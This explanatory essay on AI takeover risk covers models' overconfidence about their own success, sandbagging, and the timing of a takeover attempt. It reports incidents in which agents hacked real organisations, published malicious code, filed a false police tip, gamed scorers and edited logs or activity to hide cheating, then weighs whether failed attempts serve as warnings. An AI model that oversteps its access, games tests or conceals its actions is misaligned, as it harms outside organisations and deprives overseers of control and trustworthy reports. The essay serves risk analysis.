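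People who think any AI with a real chance of success would be quite rational would not expect it to act at the wrong time. Those who think it could still be confused about its own values and future selves expect some AIs to try to break out too early and others to wait too long.

The two sides may be right about different parts of the calculation. Estimating p₀ and p₁, the AI's chances of success, requires a good understanding of the world, so any AI capable of taking over would probably estimate them reasonably well. To estimate s and v, the AI has to predict how training will change it and decide how much it cares about what its changed self would do. An AI could be excellent at the first task but poor at the second, and it would then attack at the wrong time despite having judged its opponents correctly.

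### Do models know what they can do?

No experiment has measured how well an AI estimates its chance of taking over the world, but several have measured how well models predict their success at ordinary tasks. In Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that about 70% of the answers they rated 70% likely to be right were right. Anthropic also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. This worked well on familiar kinds of question, but the probabilities were less accurate on new kinds.

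Agents have to predict whether a whole series of actions will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well models predict their own success in three experiments. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to solve. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their success, although more capable Claude models were less overconfident.

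The second experiment made failure costly. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for a programming task it had a 50% chance of being able to do. It gained $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure, and could decline any offer. It also saw the results of its earlier jobs. Barkan and colleagues ran this sequence 512 times. A model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average, while one that could predict its success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

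All the models remained overconfident, even after failing about half the jobs they took, but some became more careful. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning roughly nothing. The models that improved mainly accepted fewer jobs, and were only slightly better at picking the right ones.

The models' choices were also roughly rational given their estimates, and on the whole the models avoided risk. Their bad decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances of success. The same could happen in a takeover. Suppose an AI's true chance of success is 5% now and 40% in a year, but it overestimates both by 30 points, at 35% and 70%. It would then act immediately if s was below 50%, instead of 12.5%. It would also prefer the gamble to the peaceful outcome worth 0.10.

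Overconfidence could also make an AI wait too long. If it was too sure it could hide its aims and protect its goal, it would overestimate s, and its developers might retrain or replace it before it acted.

An AI also needs to know how capable it is to hide its abilities well. Barkan and colleagues discuss *sandbagging*, in which an AI deliberately scores below its true ability. Suppose an AI wants to score 50 out of 100 on a test and believes it gets 80% of questions right when it tries. It would try on about 62 questions and deliberately fail the rest. If its true success rate is 60%, it would score only about 37. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their target by enough for people to notice.

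In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 software repairs and estimate their chance of success after every action. They expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Instead, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting were no better at estimating their chances than the others.

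The first two experiments ran with the models' hidden reasoning switched off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed. These tasks also had no human comparison group, and people are often overconfident too.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used harder repairs and newer models. Three models each attempted 100 tasks that required changing an average of 107 lines across four files. For each attempt, an agent running the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. It could read the code but not run the tests.

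| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After the attempt | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The agent's confidence fell during the work and was high again once it saw a finished repair. The drop was almost useless for predicting failure, because it was about as large on successful attempts as on failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 even became too pessimistic. An AI with this pattern might abandon a plan that was going well, or become more confident in a finished plan because it looked plausible.

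Kaddour and colleagues also measured how well the estimates separated successes from failures. Given one successful and one failed attempt picked at random, a model that guesses will give the successful one a higher estimate half the time. Estimates made after the attempt were higher for the successful one 51% to 58% of the time. Estimates made beforehand, with less information, were higher for the successful one 53% to 64% of the time, but with only 100 tasks the difference may be due to chance.

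Telling the agents to look for bugs before making an estimate lowered their overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad repairs about equally, and a simple statistical correction based on past results matched the average success rate much better. Such a correction requires a record of earlier attempts and their outcomes, which an AI planning its first takeover wouldn't have.

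*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate across three ways of asking for it. The estimates were useful for ranking tasks from more to less promising, but not as probabilities. According to the paper, agents that have already committed to an action tend to justify it instead of criticising it.

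All this evidence comes from fairly short tasks, mostly in programming, and from models that companies have since replaced. A model could be overconfident about repairing software but still correctly predict that it couldn't defeat an army. Or it could do worse at predicting the outcome of a takeover, which would take much longer and involve people trying to stop it. Still, the experiments weaken the argument that a capable AI will automatically know its limits, since some of these models were very good programmers but could not tell which of their repairs worked.

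Developers may be able to fix this weakness through training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method in which an agent attempts a task many times and estimates at each step how likely it is to succeed. The agent is then rewarded for estimates that match the outcomes, under a scoring rule that gives the highest average score for reporting the true probability of success. After this training, a weak agent's estimates reliably predicted success or failure early in the task in several environments.

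Companies have good reason to use such methods, because an agent that knows when it is likely to fail can stop or ask for help. But if a misaligned AI applied the same skill to its chances of taking over, it would be more likely to wait until it could succeed.

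## What reckless agents have done without being able to take over

An AI can do serious harm even if it doesn't want power and is far from able to seize it. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations, mostly while trying to finish exercises that developers or testers had set them. They were *reckless agents*, which take harmful or unauthorised actions because they misjudge what they are allowed to do, what the consequences will be, or how capable they are.

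Unreliability protects people much less from this kind of harm than from a takeover. A long plan can fail at any of its steps, but deleting a company's records may take only one. Nor do the agents need a common aim. The number of harmful acts in a day is

H = n × o × m

where n is the number of tasks agents carry out, o is the share of tasks that give an agent an opportunity to do serious harm, and m is the share of those opportunities in which it misjudges the situation and does the harm. With a million tasks a day and 1% for both o and m, H is 100. Skill and access create the opportunities, so an agent that hacks brilliantly but has poor judgement can be more dangerous than one that is bad at both.

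### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation.

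Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed what happened next from the records of about 1,300 agents and a copy of their message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got into its servers and read private database records. About 95% of them were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

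Hundreds of agents hacked Hugging Face with great skill. They did it mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it and disqualify them for cheating. They were wrong, and they learned nothing useful about the scorer from the attack.

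They had also realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. This looks much more like a systematic tendency than scattered errors, although the agents were reading one another's messages and could have persuaded each other to join. They were also a select group, since at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched ever used the board.

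Karnofsky's takeover scenario depends on many copies of an AI cooperating, and the incident is some of the first evidence of how they might. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group. The agents invented rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing one another's plans, but the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a high-stakes proposal, got no reply, and went ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent.

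The group was also easy to stop. In the early hours of 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One of these remaining agents mistook the resulting error for a sign that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover. A group trying to take over would have had to foresee both the sudden stop and the lockout.

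OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that the company had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs. In May, for example, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and pretended to be one of its administrators. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before disclosing it.

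Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and each record was millions of words long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They also thought it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which may have made the account too charitable.

### Anthropic's four incidents

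OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise and rarely questioned this.

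Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers everywhere use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose database Mythos 5 then entered. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that everything around it was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

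An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as unrelated to the exercise and stopped. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models worked alone. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models kept track of the task and pursued it with great persistence, but they were badly mistaken about where they were or what they were allowed to attack.

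Such behaviour was very rare. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found six harmful ones, about 1 in 23,500. A wider search of about 481 million records found the fourth incident again but nothing else as severe. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, using an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. The incidents seem to have been rare because the opportunity (o in the formula) was rare, even though the chance of misjudging it (m) was high.

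By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The fourth incident dates from January, so it went undiscovered for about seven months.

### The tests at AISI

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran two hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards and given them internet access so that it could measure their full abilities. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI identified 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none.

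AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst sequence, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It studied the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged real people to try to get them to run malicious code. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. AISI discovered the activity because its monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

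This case combined hacking and written persuasion, the two strengths that stand out in current models. The model chose its own targets, unlike the models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but it failed to persuade the one person whose approval it needed.

### Forms, visas and bank accounts

An agent can cause trouble without hacking skills. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It claimed to have seen someone matching the suspect's description, though the page it was reading described no suspect. Anthropic had told the model to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything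 destructive, but did not mention submitting a form.

Haiku 4.5 was good at writing a plausible tip and filling in the form, but it failed to see that a made-up witness statement could matter to a murder investigation. Any person given the same list would have understood this. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing test records and informed the police roughly nine days later.

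Anthropic found similar cases in the same review. A research model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form went to the real website when the copy failed to load, and submitted the form there. According to bdnews24's *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), the US State Department said that an Anthropic agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications and that the department had processed none of them. The article also mentions a more serious case from earlier in the year, when an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website and accessed private data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

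In October, Axios reported that large US banks had found AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases, the customers had given an AI assistant their login details, which most banks' rules forbid, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). Some agents then went beyond their instructions. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes agents that phoned the bank because they judged the call necessary for their task.

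Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* points out that these claims rest on unnamed sources at the banks. Nobody has published a count. Banks also often can't tell whether an agent is following a customer's wishes, so some of the agents they noticed may have been doing what customers wanted.

| Case | What the agents did well | What they misjudged | How consistent it was | How people found out |
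|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hacking, dividing up work | How the test was scored; whether cheating justified an attack | Over 90% of those active on the board joined | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Hacking | Whether a real company was part of the exercise | Same target in four runs | Review of old records |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Hacking, persistence | Whether the internet was real | One run; about 80% when recreated | Review of old records |
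| AISI | Hacking, writing to people | Whether strangers were fair targets | 10 of 122 runs, nearly all the actions by one model | Unusual network traffic |
| Philadelphia police | Filling in forms, plausible writing | What the instructions implied but left out | One known case | Review of old records |
| US banks | Using websites and telephones | What the customer had authorised | Unknown | Banks noticed the activity |

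The Decoder reports that METR has counted 44 incidents involving the big developers' agents. Some agents escaped from tests, some falsified their results, and others did things their users had not wanted. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents carried out, so the total can't be turned into a rate. The total also depends on how thoroughly companies search their records, so a company that reports more incidents may not be more careless. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed one of its four incidents.

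### Does unreliability keep access low?

One hopeful argument is that unreliable agents should have little access, and so little chance to do damage, because people don't give important work to someone who keeps making mistakes.

In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Greenblatt agrees that people mostly keep AI out of high-stakes settings, give it limited permissions, and check its work where mistakes would be serious. But they do so because AI isn't yet capable enough to make wider use worthwhile. As it improves, companies will let it run by itself, on a huge scale and with broad permissions, because that will be very productive.

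Greenblatt has roughly estimated how fast the danger grows. He guesses that AI able to triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover, if its developer made no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. His guess rises to 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold and 25% for AI that can only just fully automate it. He calls these figures very uncertain. They include both the danger from AI that is better at seizing power and the effect of wider access.

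Better judgement doesn't necessarily make up for wider access. Suppose developers improve the agents in the earlier example so that they misjudge 0.1% of their opportunities, down from 1%. Their owners respond by giving them five times as many tasks and letting them into sensitive systems in 10% of those tasks instead of 1%. The number of harmful acts then rises from 100 a day to 5,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 500. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a real example. Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned so far but also the one with the greatest alignment risk, partly because people could use it productively with less supervision.

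The incidents of 2026 count even more strongly against the hopeful argument, because in hardly any of them did anyone check an agent's reliability before deciding how much access to give it. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they got there anyway. Anthropic's models had access by mistake. AISI gave models access to see what they would do. Bank customers handed over their passwords for convenience. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Mother Jones that "very few deployers of AI know how to test that AI well".

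Uneven abilities make it harder even for a careful owner to decide how much access to give an agent. Owners usually give an agent wider access because it is good at work they can see, such as writing code. Opus 4.7's skill at hacking was no indication that it would attack a real company because of the company's name. An owner could reasonably expect a human expert with that much skill to know better.

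The argument still has some force. The most damaging incidents happened in tests that ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic found that one of the filters on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Banks have also reacted much as the argument predicts, with many limiting agents to reading account information and some blocking them completely. But Haiku 4.5 needed no special access to mislead the police, since anyone on the internet could fill in the form. Agents can do harm with permissions that don't look dangerous, and owners will probably be less careful with those.

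### The dispute over the word "rogue"

News reports usually describe these agents as having gone rogue. Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026), for example, called the tip "the latest incident of rogue behavior". In the Techdirt article, the journalist Glyn Moody objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures important issues. He doesn't think the incidents were trivial, and he links them to researchers' calls for a slowdown.

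There is a good case that the tests were at fault. The agents in the hacking exercises had been told to attack something. OpenAI's agents had often received impossible tasks. Anthropic gave its models false information about the internet in their prompt and did not specify which systems were off limits. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI as admitting that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

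Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind because of an experiment that tested the objection. If false information had been the whole cause, correcting it should have stopped the attacks, so Anthropic edited the evidence the models saw and restarted them from various points in the original runs.

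The results differed between models. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped on its own in July's account, carried on in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck.

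Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 one piece of evidence at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less reliably when the correct conclusion would have meant giving up. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". It calls the second fault "recklessness", meaning a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

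The other investigations also suggest that the tests weren't solely to blame. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. A faulty test can explain how an agent got near a real company's computers, but not why hundreds of agents joined an attack they knew was out of scope.

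But the investigators found no agent that had abandoned its task for aims of its own, which the word "rogue" also suggests. Anthropic saw no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of its four incidents, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. PhillyVoice attributes such persistence to training that rewards an agent whenever it succeeds, even by cutting corners. If that is right, the incidents are related to reward hacking.

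The evidence on deception is less reassuring. Anthropic reports that its models never tried to conceal what they had done, but its assessment leaves out the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 edited its own activity to look innocent. At least a fifth of the OpenAI agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% tampered with them in small tests. The reasons they gave were always about fooling the scoring program, never people. This is some distance from scheming, since the agents were hiding cheating on a single test, but they were practising a skill that a schemer would need.

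### Harm that nobody can undo

In several of these cases, luck and routine precautions limited the damage without the agents behaving any better. The software library's security system removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, a spam filter stopped the false tip, and a maintainer rejected the malicious code.

Some of the other damage is permanent. Hugging Face can change its passwords, but once an outsider has copied private records, nobody can make them private again. The same is true of Australians' Medicare data. Opus 4.7 both downloaded and deleted records, and deleted records can't be recovered unless someone kept a copy. Tom's Hardware reports that an unsupervised agent deleted the entire edit of a television programme a few weeks before broadcast, which forced the programme off the air. Money can also be unrecoverable, and Engadget notes that US banks would probably not have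 to refund a customer whose agent made a bad payment, because the customer chose to give it the login.

Mythos 5 mistook a real network for a simulated one. An agent that made the same mistake while controlling a chemical plant or hospital ventilators could kill people, even without a plan or much reliability. In a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, a single error could start an epidemic that spread far beyond anything the agent could access.

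Agents could also do lasting harm to people's ability to oversee AI. The OpenAI agents got into parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If agents with such access altered the data or test results used to train the next model, developers might never discover which of the model's behaviors came from the tampering. If an agent copied itself to outside computers, which none of Anthropic's agents tried to do, its developer might never find all the copies. The developer would then have lost control of the agent, even if the copies were far too unreliable to take over anything.

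Whether people can repair a mistake often depends on how soon they notice it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip. If agents made 100 harmful mistakes a day and nobody noticed for that long, they would make 7,200. A company that kept its backups for 30 days could by then no longer recover any file the agents had deleted in the first six weeks.

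## Whether failed attempts would serve as a warning

An AI that tries to seize power too early and fails would show people that later systems might try again. A *warning shot* is a visible, non-fatal misaligned action that could prompt people to respond before a worse one. Many people who expect AI to stay flawed for a long time count on warning shots to keep humanity safe. But a failed attempt makes the next one less dangerous only if each of six steps succeeds.

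| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A misaligned AI makes an attempt | It waits until it can win |
| Someone notices | The AI hides its tracks, or nobody is looking |
| Investigators trace the event to an AI | It resembles the work of human hackers |
| They conclude that the AI's aims or judgement were at fault | It resembles an ordinary bug or a badly designed test |
| People respond | Responding is expensive, and competitors carry on |
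| The response removes the cause | It blocks one route, or teaches the AI to hide |

A failed attempt leads to an effective response only if all six steps go well. If each step has an 80% chance of going well once the earlier ones have, this happens about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). At 50% per step, the figure is 1.6%. Repeated attempts improve the odds. With a 26% chance each, five independent attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one effective response. But they might not be independent, because the same few companies would investigate most of them, and a company that had explained away one attempt could reuse that explanation for the next.

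### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes how early accidents could even make people overconfident. In his story, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AI. Some people call for regulation, and others for smarter systems that make fewer mistakes. Engineers build the smarter systems and accidents become rarer, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI, which is true of every system they have used so far.

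Researchers then develop an AI that can improve itself, and it behaves better and better in a sealed test environment. Anyone who still objects has to argue against a long record of false alarms, a clear statistical trend, excellent test results and large industries with money at stake. Bostrom argues that the trend can reverse. More intelligence makes a weak system less accident-prone but a strong system with the wrong goal more dangerous. The treacherous turn, when the AI stops cooperating because it no longer needs to, comes after that reversal.

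Two of Bostrom's variations would give people even less warning. In one, developers tell an AI to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money, because those are the best methods it knows. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. Until then it had no secret plan, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing. In the other, an AI expects its developers to replace it with a successor that has a similar goal, so it doesn't mind being shut down. It deliberately malfunctions in a way that leads the engineers to a reassuring but false conclusion, and they trust the successor more. People would notice and investigate this failure, but their response would leave them worse off.

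Each additional good test result also adds less reassurance. Suppose that of 100 AI systems, 80 are safe, 10 are openly unsafe, and 10 are unsafe but imitate safe ones perfectly. Testing can eliminate the 10 openly unsafe systems, which raises the chance that a randomly chosen system is safe from 80% to 80/90, or about 89%. More tests of the same kind can't raise it further, because the imitators pass them all.

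In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review that shares its title with Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to consider it especially likely. He argued that developers build and teach an AI rather than picking one at random from all possible minds, and that its dealings with people influence what it becomes. He suggested experiments on AI well below human level to find out when systems turn on their makers, and whether a closer relationship with them makes this less likely.

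The alternative to Bostrom's view is that an AI with bad values would reveal them before it could hide them. People in later online discussions call this the "sordid stumble", a phrase that does not appear in Goertzel's review. The two sides disagree mainly about how long an AI would be too clumsy to hide its bad values and how obvious those values would be.

In a post published by the IEET, Goertzel explained why he expected an AI's good values to be genuine. His "value learning thesis" is about an AI that grows from below human level to human level while people teach it their values through everyday interaction. He argued that if this AI has little computing power to spare, it will find human values easier to adopt than to fake, because they are complicated and faking them would mean maintaining an enormous web of lies. He compared this to people who live in a foreign culture and end up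 sincerely adopting its customs. He allowed that the thesis might hold for some AI designs but not others. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, a journal article on the same thesis, calls it only "semi-formalized".

The post also discusses an argument by Richard Loosemore that comes closer to predicting a stumble. He said that an AI that responded to "maximise human happiness" by putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be ignoring nearly everything it knew about what people meant. He asked why such an AI would not have done the same with earlier instructions, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. Its developers would then have noticed the problem long before it became dangerous. The argument works well for an AI that ignores what people mean in every situation, but less well for Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing AI, which does what people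 want until it discovers the electrodes.

Today's AI doesn't fully fit either account. Models visibly misbehave long before they could take over, as the stumble predicts. But some already try to hide their misbehavior, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in simulated workplaces and Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests. Goertzel's condition about computing power also looks doubtful, since the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

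The length of the clumsy phase is hard to predict for an uneven AI, because it depends on the order in which the AI's abilities develop. If the AI became good at deception while it was still bad at planning, people might never see its bad values clearly. If it became good at planning first, they might see several obvious failures.

### How many warnings to expect

One sceptical view of takeover divides AI systems into four groups, according to whether they want to take over and whether they can.

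| | Does not want to take over | Wants to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot take over** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Can take over** | "Friendly superman" | Human extinction or enslavement |

On this view, the world will stay in the top row for a long time. A failed attempt by an AI in the top right group would make the next takeover harder, because people would learn which plan it had tried and watch for it. It would also make the next AI less likely to want to take over, because people would put more money and talent into safety research and have a real failure to study.

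A story accompanying the table illustrates the process with invented numbers. At first, one AI in a million is friendly and one in a billion could take over, so nearly all are potential warning shots. Even if most wait, a few rebel and reveal the danger. Governments ban the responsible design and companies invest in safety. One AI in a thousand is friendly in the next generation, and half are in the one after that. The share that could take over stays at one in a billion because closer monitoring cancels the gains in computing power. Eventually people have friendly AIs that can police the rest.

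The optimistic result depends heavily on the first two numbers. With odds of one in a billion, people would see about a billion incapable AIs before the first capable one. If 1% of those acted openly and 5% of their attempts led to an effective response, there would be 500,000 effective warnings. But copies of one model share their abilities and many of their faults, so counting models is more realistic than counting copies. If developers released only 20 models between the first that could make an attempt and the first that could succeed, and 10% of them acted openly, the expected number of effective warnings would be 20 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1.

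The label "warning shot" also doesn't fit every system in the group. An AI that wants to take over but knows it can't, and so waits, gives no warning. Some weak systems might not even want to take over, since they could see that they would fail.

Critics of this view answer that if an AI fails to end the world, people will build a more capable one. Its defenders reply that events before then affect the outcome. If a rogue AI killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, governments would probably pass laws and sign treaties they would never otherwise have considered, and the next rogue AI might face a thousand equally powerful safe ones.

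Another critic argues that the warning from a desperate AI's failed attack would make little difference. Such an AI might attack with a 10% chance of success because it expects a stronger rival soon. If the rival is misaligned, people have almost no time to use the warning, and if it is aligned, they would probably have been safe anyway. The argument assumes that the AI is right about its rivals and that they are its reason for acting. An overconfident AI, or one that acted because it feared retraining, could fail years before anything stronger appeared.

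The incidents of 2026 mostly belong in the top left of the table, because the agents were still pursuing the tasks they had been given. The incidents therefore give little evidence about whether a power-seeking AI would reveal itself. They are much better evidence about the later steps, because companies and governments had to notice them, explain them and decide what to do.

### From a strange event to the right explanation

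Unreliability makes a warning more likely but also harder to recognise. A perfectly reliable schemer would never slip, but one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping its pretence on each task has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand tasks. However, an unreliable AI also does many strange things for innocent reasons, and investigators have to distinguish these from signs of scheming.

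Suppose a company records 1,000 strange incidents in a year, five of which come from hidden aims. Good investigators who classify 90% of each kind correctly would identify four or five of the real cases, but would also wrongly suspect hidden aims in about 100 of the others. More than 95% of their alarms would be false, and after a year of this, their managers might start ignoring the alarms.

Incidents were already hard to notice in 2026, when some of Anthropic's went undiscovered for months. The failures people notice early may also be the clumsiest, so a list of known incidents probably makes AI look worse at hiding than it is.

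Tracing an incident to an AI can depend on luck, as when OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack. Hof (2026) reports in *More agents go rogue*, a weekly review of technology news, that an outside researcher found in September that a group of agents, at least two of them OpenAI's, had hacked into a government agency and other organisations. Outsiders often see only the damage, while the company that built the agent has the records that would explain it.

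One warning can make the next easier to find. OpenAI's disclosure of a failure improved detection at Anthropic, which searched its own records only after that disclosure. This is some of the best evidence that warnings work.

Interpreting an incident is harder. Anthropic treated its incidents mainly as an operational failure until it changed its view because of its own experiments. Hof quotes a cybersecurity engineer who was less surprised that an agent got past a control than that "nobody built the agent to stop when it hit one". On that account, the agent's designers are at fault. The engineer could be right even if the model was also reckless, but a company that sees only a design fault will add a barrier and won't try to change the model.

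Bostrom's truck and drone would probably get the first kind of repair. Their errors are in judgement, and fixing them saves lives. The danger is that people will apply the same explanation to a later system whose judgement is excellent but whose goal is wrong.

### What training leaves behind

Developers can train away only the misbehaviour they know about, so the failures that remain may be the hardest to see. Warnings would then become rarer without the AI becoming safer to the same degree.

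Suppose a model has 100 bad tendencies, 80 that show up in tests and 20 that don't. Training removes 90% of the visible ones, leaving 8 visible and 20 hidden, so the hidden share rises from 20% to 71%. The model is safer, with 28 bad tendencies instead of 100, but the developer sees a 90% reduction when the true figure is 72%.

The result is worse if training sometimes teaches a model to hide a tendency. Suppose the model still has 18 of the 72 tendencies that disappeared from the tests. It then has 46 bad tendencies left, 38 of them hidden, and its test results are the same as if training had removed all 72.

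| | Visible | Hidden | Total | Improvement seen in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| After training that removes tendencies | 8 | 20 | 28 | 90% |
| After training that hides a quarter of them | 8 | 38 | 46 | 90% |

Some findings from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* fit this worry. Training on scenarios like those in the blackmail test almost eliminated blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model still misbehaved in situations very different from the training scenarios. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested.

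Other results from the same research suggest that visible and hidden faults can have a common cause. Explaining the values behind good conduct worked much better than giving examples alone, even in conversations unlike the test. If these improvements came from a change in the model's general values, that change should also have weakened some bad tendencies that nobody had tested for.

Researchers who keep changing their tests can also find faults that the old tests miss. After blackmail had disappeared from the original test, Lynch and colleagues tried new scenarios and found secret interference, falsified records and dishonest grading. They searched for these failures deliberately, so finding them does not show that the failures had become more common.

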